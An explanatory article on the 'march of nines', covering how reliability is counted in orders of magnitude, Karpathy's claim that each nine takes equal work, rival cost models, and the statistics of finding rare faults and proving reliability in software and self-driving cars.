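# The march of nines: what each further order of reliability costs

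## What a nine is, and what the argument claims

The march of nines is an argument about how much work separates a machine that works in a demonstration from one that people can depend on. Engineers often describe reliability by counting the nines in a percentage, so a system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. According to the argument, each added nine takes at least as much work as the one before it, so a prototype that works 90% of the time may still be many years away from unsupervised use. The argument is most familiar in industries where failure has serious consequences, especially self-driving cars. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy extended it from cars to software, and it has since become a common reason for doubting that AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) will soon replace human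 workers.

### Counting nines

Reliability here means the share of attempts that succeed. The failure rate, *f*, is the share that fail, and the number of nines is a logarithm of it:

$$N = -\log_{10} f$$

A failure rate of 0.1 gives one nine and a failure rate of 0.01 gives two, so each further nine is a tenfold cut in failures. The number of nines need not be whole. A success rate of 95% is 1.3 nines, and a success rate of 50% is 0.3. Halving the failures adds 0.3 of a nine from any starting point, so a full nine takes a little over three halvings.

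| Success rate | Nines | Failures per million attempts | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 100,000 | 36.5 days |
| 99% | 2 | 10,000 | 3.7 days |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 8.8 hours |
| 99.99% | 4 | 100 | 53 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5 | 10 | 5 minutes |

The last column applies to services that should run all year, such as a website or a power grid, where reliability is measured as a share of time rather than attempts. The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses electricity to illustrate the scale in The Technium's *The March of Nines*. A household with power 99.9% of the time loses it for a whole working day each year, while one with power 99.99% of the time loses it for about an hour, even though the percentages look almost the same.

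Progress looks very different on a logarithmic scale than on an ordinary one. *The long road to autonomous vehicle safety*, an online discussion thread from 2026, starts from a hypothetical car that has an incident every 10,000 miles and a target of one every million. The car has come 1% of the way in miles between incidents, but two thirds of the way in nines, because it has four of the six it needs. Both figures are correct. The march of nines is a claim about how much work each nine takes, which determines which figure better predicts the work remaining.

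### A nine of what?

A count of nines means little until someone defines an attempt and a failure. The same human driving can have seven, eight or ten nines, depending on what counts as an attempt. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, which The Technium expresses as eight nines per mile. If the attempt is a ten-mile trip, they have seven nines. If they make 100 decisions in every mile, any of which could be fatal, they have ten nines per decision.

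The number of nines also depends on what counts as a failure. Kelly puts collisions that injure someone at about one per million miles, or six nines. Posters in *The long road to autonomous vehicle safety* count all crashes. They use 2024 totals from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, of 6.18 million crashes over 3.29 trillion miles, which is 1.88 per million miles, or 5.7 nines. They also estimate that a typical American takes six to seven years to drive 100,000 miles. That is about 15,000 miles a year, which can be used to calculate the nines per year of driving.

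| Unit of exposure | Nines, counting deaths | Nines, counting injury collisions | Nines, counting all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision (100 per mile) | 10 | 8 | 7.7 |
| One mile | 8 | 6 | 5.7 |
| One ten-mile trip | 7 | 5 | 4.7 |
| One year (15,000 miles) | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

So a writer could honestly give human drivers fewer than two nines or as many as ten. The figures are rough, and nobody has measured the assumed 100 decisions a mile, but better data would not close a gap that large.

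The pattern in the table arises because, when failures are rare and independent of one another, making the unit *k* times longer multiplies the failure rate by about *k* and lowers the number of nines by about log₁₀ *k*. A ten-mile trip, for example, has about one nine fewer than a single mile. The *level* of reliability therefore depends on the unit, but the *gain* hardly does. A team that cuts failures a hundredfold adds two nines whether it counts per mile or per trip. So a statement of how many nines a project needs must name a unit, while a report of how many it has gained can leave it out.

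The rule breaks down for unreliable systems, and the systems shown in demonstrations tend to be unreliable. A car that completes 90% of single miles will complete only about 35% of ten-mile trips (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), again if failures are independent. A car that completes 90% of ten-mile trips must complete nearly 99% of single miles. Both cars could be described as working "90% of the time", but the second is almost a full nine more reliable per mile.

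Public targets often leave the unit or the type of failure unclear. CleanTechnica's *Tesla “trying to get probability of no injury above 99.999999% of miles”* discusses a tweet by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that specifies both, with injury as the failure and a mile of city driving as the unit. That is one injury in 100 million miles, a hundred times rarer than Kelly's figure for human drivers. On the earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Musk gave the same percentage as the ideal for Tesla's driverless taxis but did not specify the failure or the unit (transcript in Tesla, 2026). The target would again be a hundredfold improvement on human drivers if he meant injuries per mile, but would only match ordinary human driving if he meant deaths per mile.

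Even with the unit fixed, somebody has to score the attempts correctly. An early 2026 article in O'Reilly Radar describes a program in which a language model plays hundreds of hands of blackjack according to written strategies. The first run showed a pass rate of 57%, but the true rate was 31%. The developer found a bug in the checking step after looking at the hands and seeing that many were plainly wrong.

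### What Karpathy said

Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In the October 2025 podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why it had taken ten years to get from impressive demos to cars that drive themselves. Karpathy first answered that it had taken longer than that and was nowhere near over. He pointed to a truck from Carnegie Mellon University that drove itself in 1986. He also recalled a ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 with Waymo, the driverless-car company that began as a project at Google. The drive was perfect, and he concluded at the time that the technology was very close.

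He attributed the delay to what he called a demo-to-product gap. For some tasks the demo is easy and the product is hard, particularly where a failure has severe consequences. He then told Patel, "Every single nine is the same amount of work," which people now quote as the equal-work rule. Something that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and the second, third, fourth and fifth are still to come. He said the team went through two or three nines over about five years at Tesla, with more to go.

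Karpathy gave that last figure from memory and said he did not know the exact number. He also did not name a unit, but the unit matters less for a gain than for a level of reliability, because gaining two or three nines cuts failures by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in almost any unit. Spread over five years, that is one nine every 20 to 30 months. This estimate of his own team's work is the closest thing to a measured pace in the interview.

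The experience left him, in his words, "very unimpressed by demos". He is least impressed by demos prepared for show, and slightly more impressed by ones that visitors can try themselves. Both fall short of a product, which still has to work in real conditions, where engineers must patch many separate pockets of behaviour.

Karpathy then applied the argument to software. When programmers write code for real use, he said, a mistake can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, so failure is at least as harmful as in driving. He made an exception for "vibe coding", which means letting a model write a program with little review. Patel raised several differences between cars and software, and Karpathy granted some, including that digital things change much faster than physical ones.

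He had reasons besides the nines for forecasting that useful agents would take about a decade. Earlier in the same conversation, he listed abilities that agents lacked in October 2025, such as learning continually from experience and operating a computer well. He also described the decade as an intuition averaged over about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. He brought up the lesson from Tesla later, to reinforce a timeline he already held.

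### Where the phrase comes from

Karpathy probably did not invent the expression, though writers often credit him with it. The blackjack article in O'Reilly Radar, for example, says that he coined it from his years at Tesla. But the phrase was in use about Tesla by October 2020, five years before the interview. Kelly, who wrote his essay after hearing of Karpathy's remarks, says that it has been very common in high technology for many years. His examples are makers of silicon wafers, who have long struggled to add nines to the purity of their crystals, and web-hosting companies that boast of five nines of uptime and hope for six. He attributes the equal-work rule to "workplace folklore". Kelly gives no dated document for any of this, so his account is a long-time observer's testimony rather than proof.

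The idea was current at Tesla before October 2020, whoever coined the phrase. In Tesla's *TSLA Q3 2019 Earnings Call* (2019), Musk separated two milestones for self-driving software. He hoped for basic functionality by the end of 2019 and, by the end of 2020, software reliable enough that the driver would not need to pay attention, which allowed about a year to get from working to dependable. On the 2026 call, he said he thought "what we call the march of nines of reliability" was the only thing really holding back the growth of the driverless-taxi service. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, connected his remark with the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together cause a sizeable share of failures.

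"What we call" suggests that the phrase was in use within Tesla, where Karpathy worked for five years. He may have brought it there, picked it up there, or already known it from elsewhere in the industry. It remains unclear who said it first. In October 2025, people who had never followed Tesla began to use the phrase about language models.

Programmers had a similar joke long before. The blackjack article opens with a saying by Tom Cargill of Bell Labs that the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time, and the remaining 10% takes the other 90%. Cargill was counting code rather than failures, but he too thought that the last tenth takes as long as everything before it.

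### The argument, premise by premise

Karpathy was speaking informally and left some steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument has four premises, a conclusion about deployment, and an extension to AI agents.

1. **The usefulness of a system depends on the order of magnitude of its failure rate.** A system that fails once in twelve attempts needs a person watching it just as much as one that fails once in ten. Kelly illustrates the larger steps with invented round numbers for cars: at 90% a minder sits in every vehicle, at 99% the minder moves to a remote centre but still watches one car, and at 99.9% one minder can look after six.

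2. **Each order of magnitude costs at least as much work as the last.** Karpathy said "the same amount". Some engineers say far more, and "at least" covers them too.

3. **A convincing demonstration shows about one nine.** The audience sees a handful of attempts, under conditions that the presenter may have chosen, and a system that works 90% of the time will usually get through them.

4. **Deployment without supervision needs several nines.** Karpathy counted up to a fifth, and Musk's ideal has eight. This premise has to use the same unit as the one about demonstrations, or the distance between the two means nothing.

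5. **Therefore deployment follows the demonstration by years.** To get from work to years, one must also assume that the team does about the same amount of work each year. Suppose a job needs five nines and the demo has one. Under the equal-work rule the demo then marks a fifth of the total work, and at the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla the other four nines would take between roughly seven and ten years. Kelly reasons in the same way about Waymo, and expects at least another decade and another $25 billion before its cars can do without human helpers.

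6. **The same holds for AI agents.** Karpathy's reason is that serious software work shares the high cost of failure that made driving slow. The blackjack developer applies the argument to any program in which one call to a language model feeds the next. After eight versions, the last gain coming from a switch to a different model, the program passed 94% of hands. By the formula that is 1.2 nines, and the developer wrote of having finally earned the first.

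## How much each nine costs: three different claims

People who talk about the march of nines make three different claims about how much work each nine takes. Karpathy said that every nine takes the same amount of work (the equal-work rule). Others say that the work rises steeply, which the multiplying-work rule expresses as each nine taking a fixed multiple of the work of the one before. Some say that engineers cannot reach the next nine until they change their method, because they have hit an error floor, a failure rate that more of the same work cannot reduce.

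### What people say a nine costs

The equal-work rule has supporters among programmers as well as in self-driving. Jason Gorman applies it to AI coding agents in Codemanship's *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (August 2026). He is correcting people who see that the first 90% took a certain number of years and expect the last 10% to take a tenth as long. He bases this on the experience of people who have built high-integrity software. Within a week, Nielsen (2026) quoted the claim in *Can We Stop With the Uptime Percentages?* to explain why the figures on public status pages mislead ordinary readers.

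Some retellings of Karpathy's rule accidentally change it. Alan Zabihi, co-founder of the AI security company Superagent, wrote in October 2025 that each nine takes as much work as all the previous ones combined, and attributed this to Karpathy. The same post quotes Karpathy directly and ends by saying that each nine takes as much effort as the last. The two rules give different amounts of work from the third nine onwards.

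People who run websites usually say that each added nine takes about ten times as much money or effort. Ewerlof, in *10x/9 Rule*, holds that each added nine makes a system ten times more reliable and ten times more expensive. Osmani, in *Service Reliability Mathematics*, writes that a nine typically takes about ten times as much engineering effort.

The hundredfold figure comes from *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in Google's book on keeping large services running, which states that "an incremental improvement in reliability may cost 100x more than the previous increment." This cost includes both spare machines and engineers who could have been building new features. The chapter does not define the size of an increment, and "may" allows for much cheaper ones. BestHub's summary of the same material changes the increment to "each additional 9".

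The table gives the work for five nines under each rule, if the first nine costs one unit.

| Rule | Work for each of the five nines | Total | Share of the work done at the first nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 20% |
| As much as all earlier nines together | 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 16 | 6% |
| Ten times the last | 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 11,111 | 0.009% |
| 100 times the last | 1, 100, 10,000, 1 million, 100 million | about 101 million | 0.000001% |

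Suppose one programmer gets a small web service to its first nine in a week. Five nines would then take that programmer five weeks under the equal-work rule, about 210 years under the tenfold rule, and nearly two million years under the hundredfold rule. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google sets an internal target of 99.999% for some of its own services, so the work cannot grow a hundredfold at every step, though it may well do so at one hard step.

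Kelly's essay in The Technium contains all three claims. He reports the folklore that each nine takes as much work as the last, adds that some technologists think each takes ten times as much, and then says that nobody reaches the next nine by doing more of the same. He also describes driverless cars as "several nines away" and forecasts that Waymo's next step will cost another $25 billion, as much as everything spent so far. That forecast may turn out to be right, but it doesn't follow from any of the three claims as he states them. Under the equal-work rule, it holds only if Waymo already has exactly half the nines it needs. If each nine instead costs as much as all the earlier ones together, $25 billion pays for only one, and three would cost $175 billion. Under the tenfold rule, one more nine would cost about $225 billion.

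### The mathematics

Let *W* be all the work done so far and *c* the work that one nine takes. The equal-work rule says that the number of nines is *W/c*, so the failure rate is

$$f = 10^{-W/c}$$

Under the equal-work rule, failures fall exponentially with work, because each further block of work removes the same fraction of the failures that remain, however few they are. This makes it the optimistic one of the three claims, although people usually quote it as a warning.

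Even if every nine takes the same amount of work, that amount may differ from the work of building the prototype. *High Reliability at Minimum Cost*, a paper by Jones from NASA's Ames Research Center, cites a rule of thumb from the systems engineer Eberhardt Rechtin that halving the failure rate takes as much effort as the original development. A nine is 3.3 halvings, so by this rule each nine takes 3.3 times as much work as the prototype. If the prototype has one nine, building it is 7% of the work of reaching five nines, compared with 20% in the table.

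The multiplying-work rule leads to a power law, in which the failure rate depends on work through a fixed exponent α:

$$f \propto W^{-\alpha}$$

To cut failures tenfold, a team must multiply its total work by 10^(1/α), which is 10 when the exponent α is 1 and 100 when it is 0.5. If total work only doubles with each nine, α is about 3.3. Jones surveyed the cost formulas engineers have proposed and found that power laws could approximate all of them. In the range he gives, each nine multiplies the total cost by between 1.8 and about 300.

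An error floor adds a constant that work does not touch:

$$f = f_{\text{floor}} + kW^{-\alpha}$$

With a floor of 0.5%, a team can reach two nines but never three, however much it spends on the same method. Web services often have a floor because, as Treynor and colleagues explain, a service cannot be more available than the services it depends on. In their worked example, the delay before anyone investigates an outage sets another floor. Monitoring takes two minutes to raise the alarm, and the engineer on call takes up to five more to begin investigating. Five nines allow about five minutes of downtime a year, so one complete outage could break the target before anyone had looked at it. The team would have to make the system recover by itself, since hiring more engineers would not help. Kelly has this kind of change in mind when he says that extrapolation fails.

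A single project can show all three patterns. Forbes, Long and colleagues (2008), in *Developing a Reliability Investment Model*, a study for the US Department of Defense, modelled the stage in which engineers run equipment until it fails, find the cause and fix it. Lee and Long (2020) later presented a model of the same kind, with one equation for failures and one for cost. In simplified form, and leaving out faults that managers decide not to fix, the 2008 equations are

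$$\text{failure rate} = \lambda_0\left[(1-\mu) + \frac{\mu}{1+\tau}\right], \qquad \text{cost} = A\tau + B\ln(1+\tau)$$

λ₀ is the initial failure rate, τ is test time on a scaled clock, and μ is the share of a fault's failures that an average fix removes. *A* sets the cost of testing and *B* the cost of fixing.

If fixes work perfectly (μ = 1), each nine requires ten times as much total test time, counting from τ = −1, so the cost of testing grows roughly tenfold per nine. The cost of repairs grows only with the logarithm of test time, so it rises by the same amount for every nine. An engineer who thinks mainly of the repairs could therefore honestly report that each nine takes the same work, while the manager who pays for the testing reports that each takes ten times more than the last.

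Fixes do not work perfectly, though. Forbes and colleagues give about 70% as a typical value of μ, based on the US Army's experience. At that value, the failure rate cannot fall below 30% of its starting value, a gain of about half a nine. Reaching 50% of the starting rate takes 2.5 units of test time, 35% takes 13, and 31% takes 69. To get below 30%, engineers need better fixes or a new design.

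This model's fit to real projects is less certain than its algebra. Forbes and colleagues calibrated it on Army experts' cost estimates for 26 cases, not on observed costs, and its results differed from those estimates by 19% on average.

### From work to years

Forecasts are about dates, and none of these rules mentions time. To get from work to years, one has to know how fast the work is piling up. If a team's total work grows by a factor *g* each year, a power law gives

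$$\text{years per nine} = \frac{1}{\alpha \log_{10} g}$$

| Exponent α | Total work multiplies per nine by | Years per nine, work doubling yearly | Years per nine, work growing fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion | 33 | 14 |

So nines can arrive at a steady pace even when each takes far more work than the last. With an exponent of 0.5, reaching each nine takes a hundred times the total work needed to reach the one before. If a field's inputs grow fivefold a year, its nines still arrive about every three years. Under the equal-work rule, the same growth would make them arrive faster and faster. Evenly spaced nines in a field with fast-growing spending are therefore evidence against that rule.

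The pace stays steady only while inputs keep growing. In the mildest row of the table, where the exponent is 1 and inputs grow fivefold a year, each nine takes 1.4 years. If the budget then stayed flat, the next nine would take between five and six years, and the one after that about 56 years.

The effort needed to add a nine can also fall over time, because engineers inherit tools and knowledge from earlier projects. In Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Benjamin Treynor Sloss writes that the company spends far less effort per server than it did 20 years ago and has much better reliability. Its computing power grew more than a thousandfold in that time, so total effort may still have risen. But a new service on Google's current platform gets some of its nines from work others did years ago, so counting only the new team's hours understates the effort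 behind them.

### What the cost claims rest on

The claims about websites are based on experience. Ewerlof says he was suspicious of the tenfold rule until he looked at the maths and thought over his own career, but the maths he shows covers only downtime. For cost, he lists things that get more expensive, such as rewritten code, spare machines, better suppliers and engineers on call, and concedes that the total depends on the product. KodeKloud, a training company, gives monthly bills for two imaginary firms and labels the numbers illustrative. One firm's bill rises about ninefold for a fourth nine, and the other's rises fivefold for a fifth. Google's chapter has no figures to support its factor of 100.

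Real cost data come mostly from military equipment, where programme offices record budgets as well as breakdowns. Forbes and colleagues collected 17 American programmes, from helicopter parts to whole aircraft, and compared the money spent on reliability with the gain in average running time between failures. To put a pump and a transport plane on one scale, they divided each investment by the price of one production unit. They found

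$$\frac{\text{investment}}{\text{unit price}} = \left(\frac{\text{gain}}{0.3659}\right)^{2.119}$$

where the gain is the increase in time between failures divided by its old value. A doubling costs about eight times the unit price, and a full nine costs nearly 900 times. For large gains, a further nine multiplies the investment by more than 130.

This is weaker support for a steep multiplying-work rule than it first appears. The formula fits fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, but only one of the 17 programmes, a fighter radar, gained a full nine. The median programme did not quite double its time between failures, a gain of 0.3 of a nine, so any price for a second nine is an extrapolation. The slope is also uncertain. Slides from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, show a fit to other data that would put the multiple at about 730. And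 because the formula compares different machines and divides investment by unit price, cheap parts can drive the result. One set of engine seals had a unit price of under $1,000, which makes even a modest investment look very large. Jones, who reuses the formula, calls the unit price the "original cost", which makes reliability sound far more expensive relative to development than the study found.

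Two programmes in the data allow a closer comparison, because both improved the equipment that generates inert gas aboard the C-17 transport plane and both started from the same reliability. One spent $5.6 million and nearly doubled the time between failures. The other spent $82 million and raised it 4.6 times. At the first programme's price per nine, the larger gain should have cost about $13 million, so it cost more than six times what the equal-work rule predicts. Two separate projects, perhaps with different designs, prove little, but they do suggest that the cost per nine rises.

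An older study for the RAND Corporation, Alexander's *The Cost and Benefits of Reliability in Military Equipment* (1988), found that costs rose much more slowly. From more than fifty observations, including detailed studies of seven systems, he estimated that doubling reliability added about 20% to development spending and that a fivefold gain added at least 50%. If a doubling adds 20%, a fivefold gain should add 46% under the equal-work rule, which is close to his estimate. A fivefold gain costs 19 times as much as a doubling in the formula of Forbes and colleagues, but only 2.5 times as much, or a little more, in Alexander's figures. The choice of yardstick cannot explain that difference, because it cancels out of the ratio.

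Alexander's numbers do not establish the equal-work rule either, because Jones fits a power law to them just as well, with total cost growing by a factor of 1.8 per nine. The two curves agree up to a fivefold gain and then diverge. Three nines would add about two development budgets under equal work and more than four and a half under Jones's power law. Alexander also warned that his estimates were too optimistic for a typical programme, since organisations tend to start reliability projects where improvement looks cheap. Both military studies cover too small a range to settle the argument, and Jones concludes that data on the cost of gradually improving a single system seem to be unavailable.

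### Two or three nines in five years

Karpathy's recollection in his interview with Patel concerns a single system, unlike the military data. But he gives only the gain and the time it took, not the amount of work. Tesla's inputs were not constant. Teslarati quotes him as saying that the company had no computer-vision team when he arrived, because it was only then moving away from an outside supplier, and that he came to spend most of his days on meetings, strategy and growing the organisation.

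The power law that fits his recollection depends heavily on how much the total work on the system grew during his five years. The growth factors below are assumptions.

| Growth in total work over five years | Multiple of total work per nine, if the team gained two | If it gained three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 10 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 |

The equal-work rule also fits every row, because a start and an end don't determine the path between them. Karpathy may have had good reasons for his rule from watching the work, but the number he remembered isn't evidence for it.

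Even rough data would help decide between the rules, because they disagree by so much. A company could publish the engineering hours, test miles and computing it used to reach the second nine and then the third, for one product and with one definition of failure. If the third nine took about as much as the second, that would favour the equal-work rule. If it took ten times as much, that would favour the website engineers' rule. A longer series of figures could also reveal a floor, where the failure rate stopped falling even though work continued.

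## Why the next nine is harder: rare failures and the cost of proof

The rules for what a nine costs describe a pattern but don't explain it. The most common explanation is that rare failures are hard to find. When engineers test a system and repair whatever fails, they find the frequent failures first, and the rest take longer to appear. Proof is a separate difficulty, because even a system that already has its next nine must run for a long time before its makers can show that it does. Finding failures and proving reliability both depend on exposure, meaning the hours, miles or attempts a system has been through.

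### Finding and fixing

Suppose that a program starts with *N* faults, and that fault *i* causes failures at random, λᵢ times an hour on average. The chance that this fault has stayed hidden for *t* hours is $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. If engineers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure, the failure rate they should expect after *t* hours is

$$f(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

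Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a ceiling for this sum that doesn't depend on the individual rates. A fault that fails often has almost certainly gone by time *t*, and a very rare one does little harm even if it remains. The worst fault lies in between. Setting the derivative of $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ to zero shows that it is the one with λ = 1/*t*, which fails once on average in the time elapsed so far, and that it contributes 1/(*et*) to the expected failure rate. No fault can contribute more, so

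$$f(t) \le \frac{N}{e\,t}$$

After a million hours, a program that began with 1,000 faults should fail at most about 3.7 times in every 10,000 hours, or once every 2,700 hours. After ten million hours, the maximum failure rate is ten times lower. The derivation assumes that people keep using the program in the same way, that repairing one fault leaves the others unchanged, and that engineers correctly repair every fault the first time it causes a failure.

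A program reaches this ceiling only if all its faults cause failures equally often, and then only for a moment. If each of the 1,000 faults causes a failure once in a million hours, the program is at the ceiling after a million hours, but its failure rate falls tenfold with every 2.3 million hours of running. This is the equal-work rule, with work measured as exposure. Some of the cases Bishop and Bloomfield work through show that the exposure needed for a nine depends on how widely the failure rates differ.

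| How often the faults fail | How the total failure rate falls in the long run | Exposure for one more nine |
|---|---|---|
| All equally often | Exponentially | The same further amount each time |
| Rates follow an exponential distribution | As 1/*t*² | Total must grow about 3 times |
| Equal numbers of faults in each tenfold band of rates | As 1/*t* | Total must grow 10 times |
| Endlessly many faults, each vanishingly rare | Not at all | No amount is enough |

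So finding and fixing faults can take the same work for each nine, take several times more work for each nine, or reach an error floor. When each tenfold band of failure rates contains the same number of faults, each nine requires fixing the same number, but finding them takes ten times as long as it did for the previous nine.

An example from NASA shows that a program may need few repairs but a very long time to find the bugs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reanalysed an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, five repairs cut the chance of failure on each input from 98% to 0.08%. On the line they fitted, each repair cut failures about fourfold, so each extra nine took between one and two repairs. At that rate the program would need 23 repairs to reach a standard for life-critical systems of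 one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running at ten inputs a second.

### How rare the remaining faults are

The best-known evidence that faults differ this widely is Adams's 1984 study of IBM products. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that about a third of the faults in that study each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Together, 300 such faults would cause one failure every 17 years on a single machine, so finding and repairing them all would take a lot of work for very little gain in reliability.

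Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, suggest a reason for the spread. A program usually has to take a particular path through many branches to reach a fault, and the chance of taking that path is the product of the chances at each branch. Products of many random factors tend towards a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. They cite Mullen, who found that this curve fitted the IBM data better than the power law Adams had used. Mullen's estimates for five IBM products imply that the failure rates of the middle 95% of faults span four to six powers of ten.

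If the failure rates of faults follow a log-normal distribution, the factor by which exposure must grow to gain another nine changes as testing goes on. It starts above ten, while most faults are too rare to have appeared, and drops below ten once the program has run long enough for a typical fault to have caused a failure. Later nines still need more total exposure, but the factor shrinks, so extrapolating from a steep early trend can overestimate how much they need.

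Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command-and-control system that was probably still at an early stage. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. If that trend is a power law, its exponent is about 0.53, and a full nine would take roughly 80 times as much test time. These figures come from one program and one statistical model, although Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently found diminishing returns in their own work.

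Hardware engineers plot similar curves, and SaRS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* has a chapter on the two standard versions. Duane's model treats the cumulative failure rate (total failures divided by total test time) as a power law in test time. Crow gave the power law a statistical form in 1974, according to HBK's *practical methods for analyzing the reliability of repairable systems*. With an exponent of 0.3, each nine would take more than 2,000 times as much test time as the last.

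A falling Duane curve can also hide an error floor. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, offers a different model, in which early defects die out exponentially and leave a constant failure rate. The cumulative rate keeps falling long after the system has stopped improving, because it averages the early failures over more and more hours. An engineer who extended the curve would therefore predict more nines than further testing could achieve.

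Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling has held up fairly well against field data. For a telephone-switching system called Tropico-R, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times longer than the ceiling required, but it dropped as new sites installed the switch, apparently because they used it in new ways. A refined version that also uses the initial failure rate predicted performance to within a factor of three as failures fell from about one a day to about one a year, a gain of 2.6 nines, or about as many as Karpathy remembered from Tesla. But the theory needs an estimate of the number of faults, which software engineers can base on the length of the code. Nobody has a comparable way to count the situations that a self-driving car might handle wrongly.

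### The long tail on the road

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, uses two imaginary cars to show why that number matters. Both cars meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and their makers each test for a billion miles and fix whatever they find. One car can meet 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000. The last two rows of the table extend his example, assuming perfect repairs.

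| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises before testing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds met during testing | Nearly all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |
| Nines gained | 4.3 | 0.004 |

Early testing would hardly distinguish the two cars. After ten million miles, each company would have met about ten surprises, nearly all of them different from one another. A company can tell which car it has only by seeing whether old surprises recur, and by then it has done most of the driving. This makes it hard to forecast from early progress, since the same record is consistent with rapid future gains or almost none.

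Koopman concluded from this in a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety simply by driving, failing and fixing. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post in an online AI forum, goes further, concluding that iterative improvement can't handle long tails at all. That is nearly true of the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise, at least for its first billion miles, but it is too strong as a general rule. Where faults are spread evenly across the bands, the failure rate keeps falling as exposure grows.

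By the time he wrote *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman had become more pessimistic. He points out that ordinary things can combine in surprising ways. A person resting a hand on a signpost and a construction worker holding a stop sign both consist of a person, a pole and a sign, but a car should drive on from the first once the way is clear and wait at the second until the worker turns the sign. There are so many such combinations that he considers the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes. He thinks companies need to catch only enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk, but that doing so is easily a decade away, if it is possible.

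Rare cases are also hard to learn from, even once a company has the data. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) attribute this to how neural networks are trained. Each training step averages over a batch of examples to estimate how to adjust the network. If only one example in a million bears on safety, the rest add noise without improving the estimate. Liu and Feng show that the variance of the estimate is then at least a million times what it would be if engineers could leave the other examples out. Their proof assumes that ordinary examples are as noisy as critical ones, which they consider most plausible early in training.

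Engineers can avoid much of this by choosing the right examples, but Liu and Feng explain why that is difficult. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses that the car handled well. Even a recording of a crash may be mostly uneventful driving. An event that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many miles to record, and someone still has to identify the part of the recording that matters.

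### The cost of proof

A system can be reliable before anyone can prove it. Suppose that it has a failure rate of *f* and gets through *n* independent trials without failing. The chance of that is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that a tester cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

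By the rule of three, if a system passes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing two nines of reliability therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and each further nine takes ten times as many, so three nines take 3,000 and four take 30,000. If one failure occurs, the 3 becomes 4.7, and the tester needs over 50% more trials.

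The formula shows why a demonstration is weak evidence. Ten perfect runs rule out only failure rates above 26%. Showing even one nine takes 29 perfect runs under conditions that represent normal use.

A system that only just meets its target has a 5% chance of getting through such a test without a failure. One that fails a tenth as often as its target allows has a 74% chance. To have a good chance of proving a nine quickly, a company therefore needs a system that already has roughly one nine more than it is trying to prove.

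RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), the best-known application of this calculation to cars, found that a driverless fleet would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills people no more often than human drivers do. That is more than 18,000 years of driving at 15,000 miles a year, and a single death would raise the required mileage. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take nearly nine billion miles at the human rate. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) also puts the mileage needed to validate safety claims in the billions.

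Companies need fewer test miles if they count something more common than deaths, such as crashes. Human drivers have about 1.88 crashes of all kinds per million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that a car crashes no more often than they do. That is about 170 times less driving than a test based on deaths would take. But a crash-free record is weak evidence about deaths unless the car's crashes are about as deadly as human drivers' crashes.

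Aircraft systems would take far longer to test. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini explain why requirements this strict can be reasonable. A critical system with one catastrophic failure per billion hours would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many such systems.

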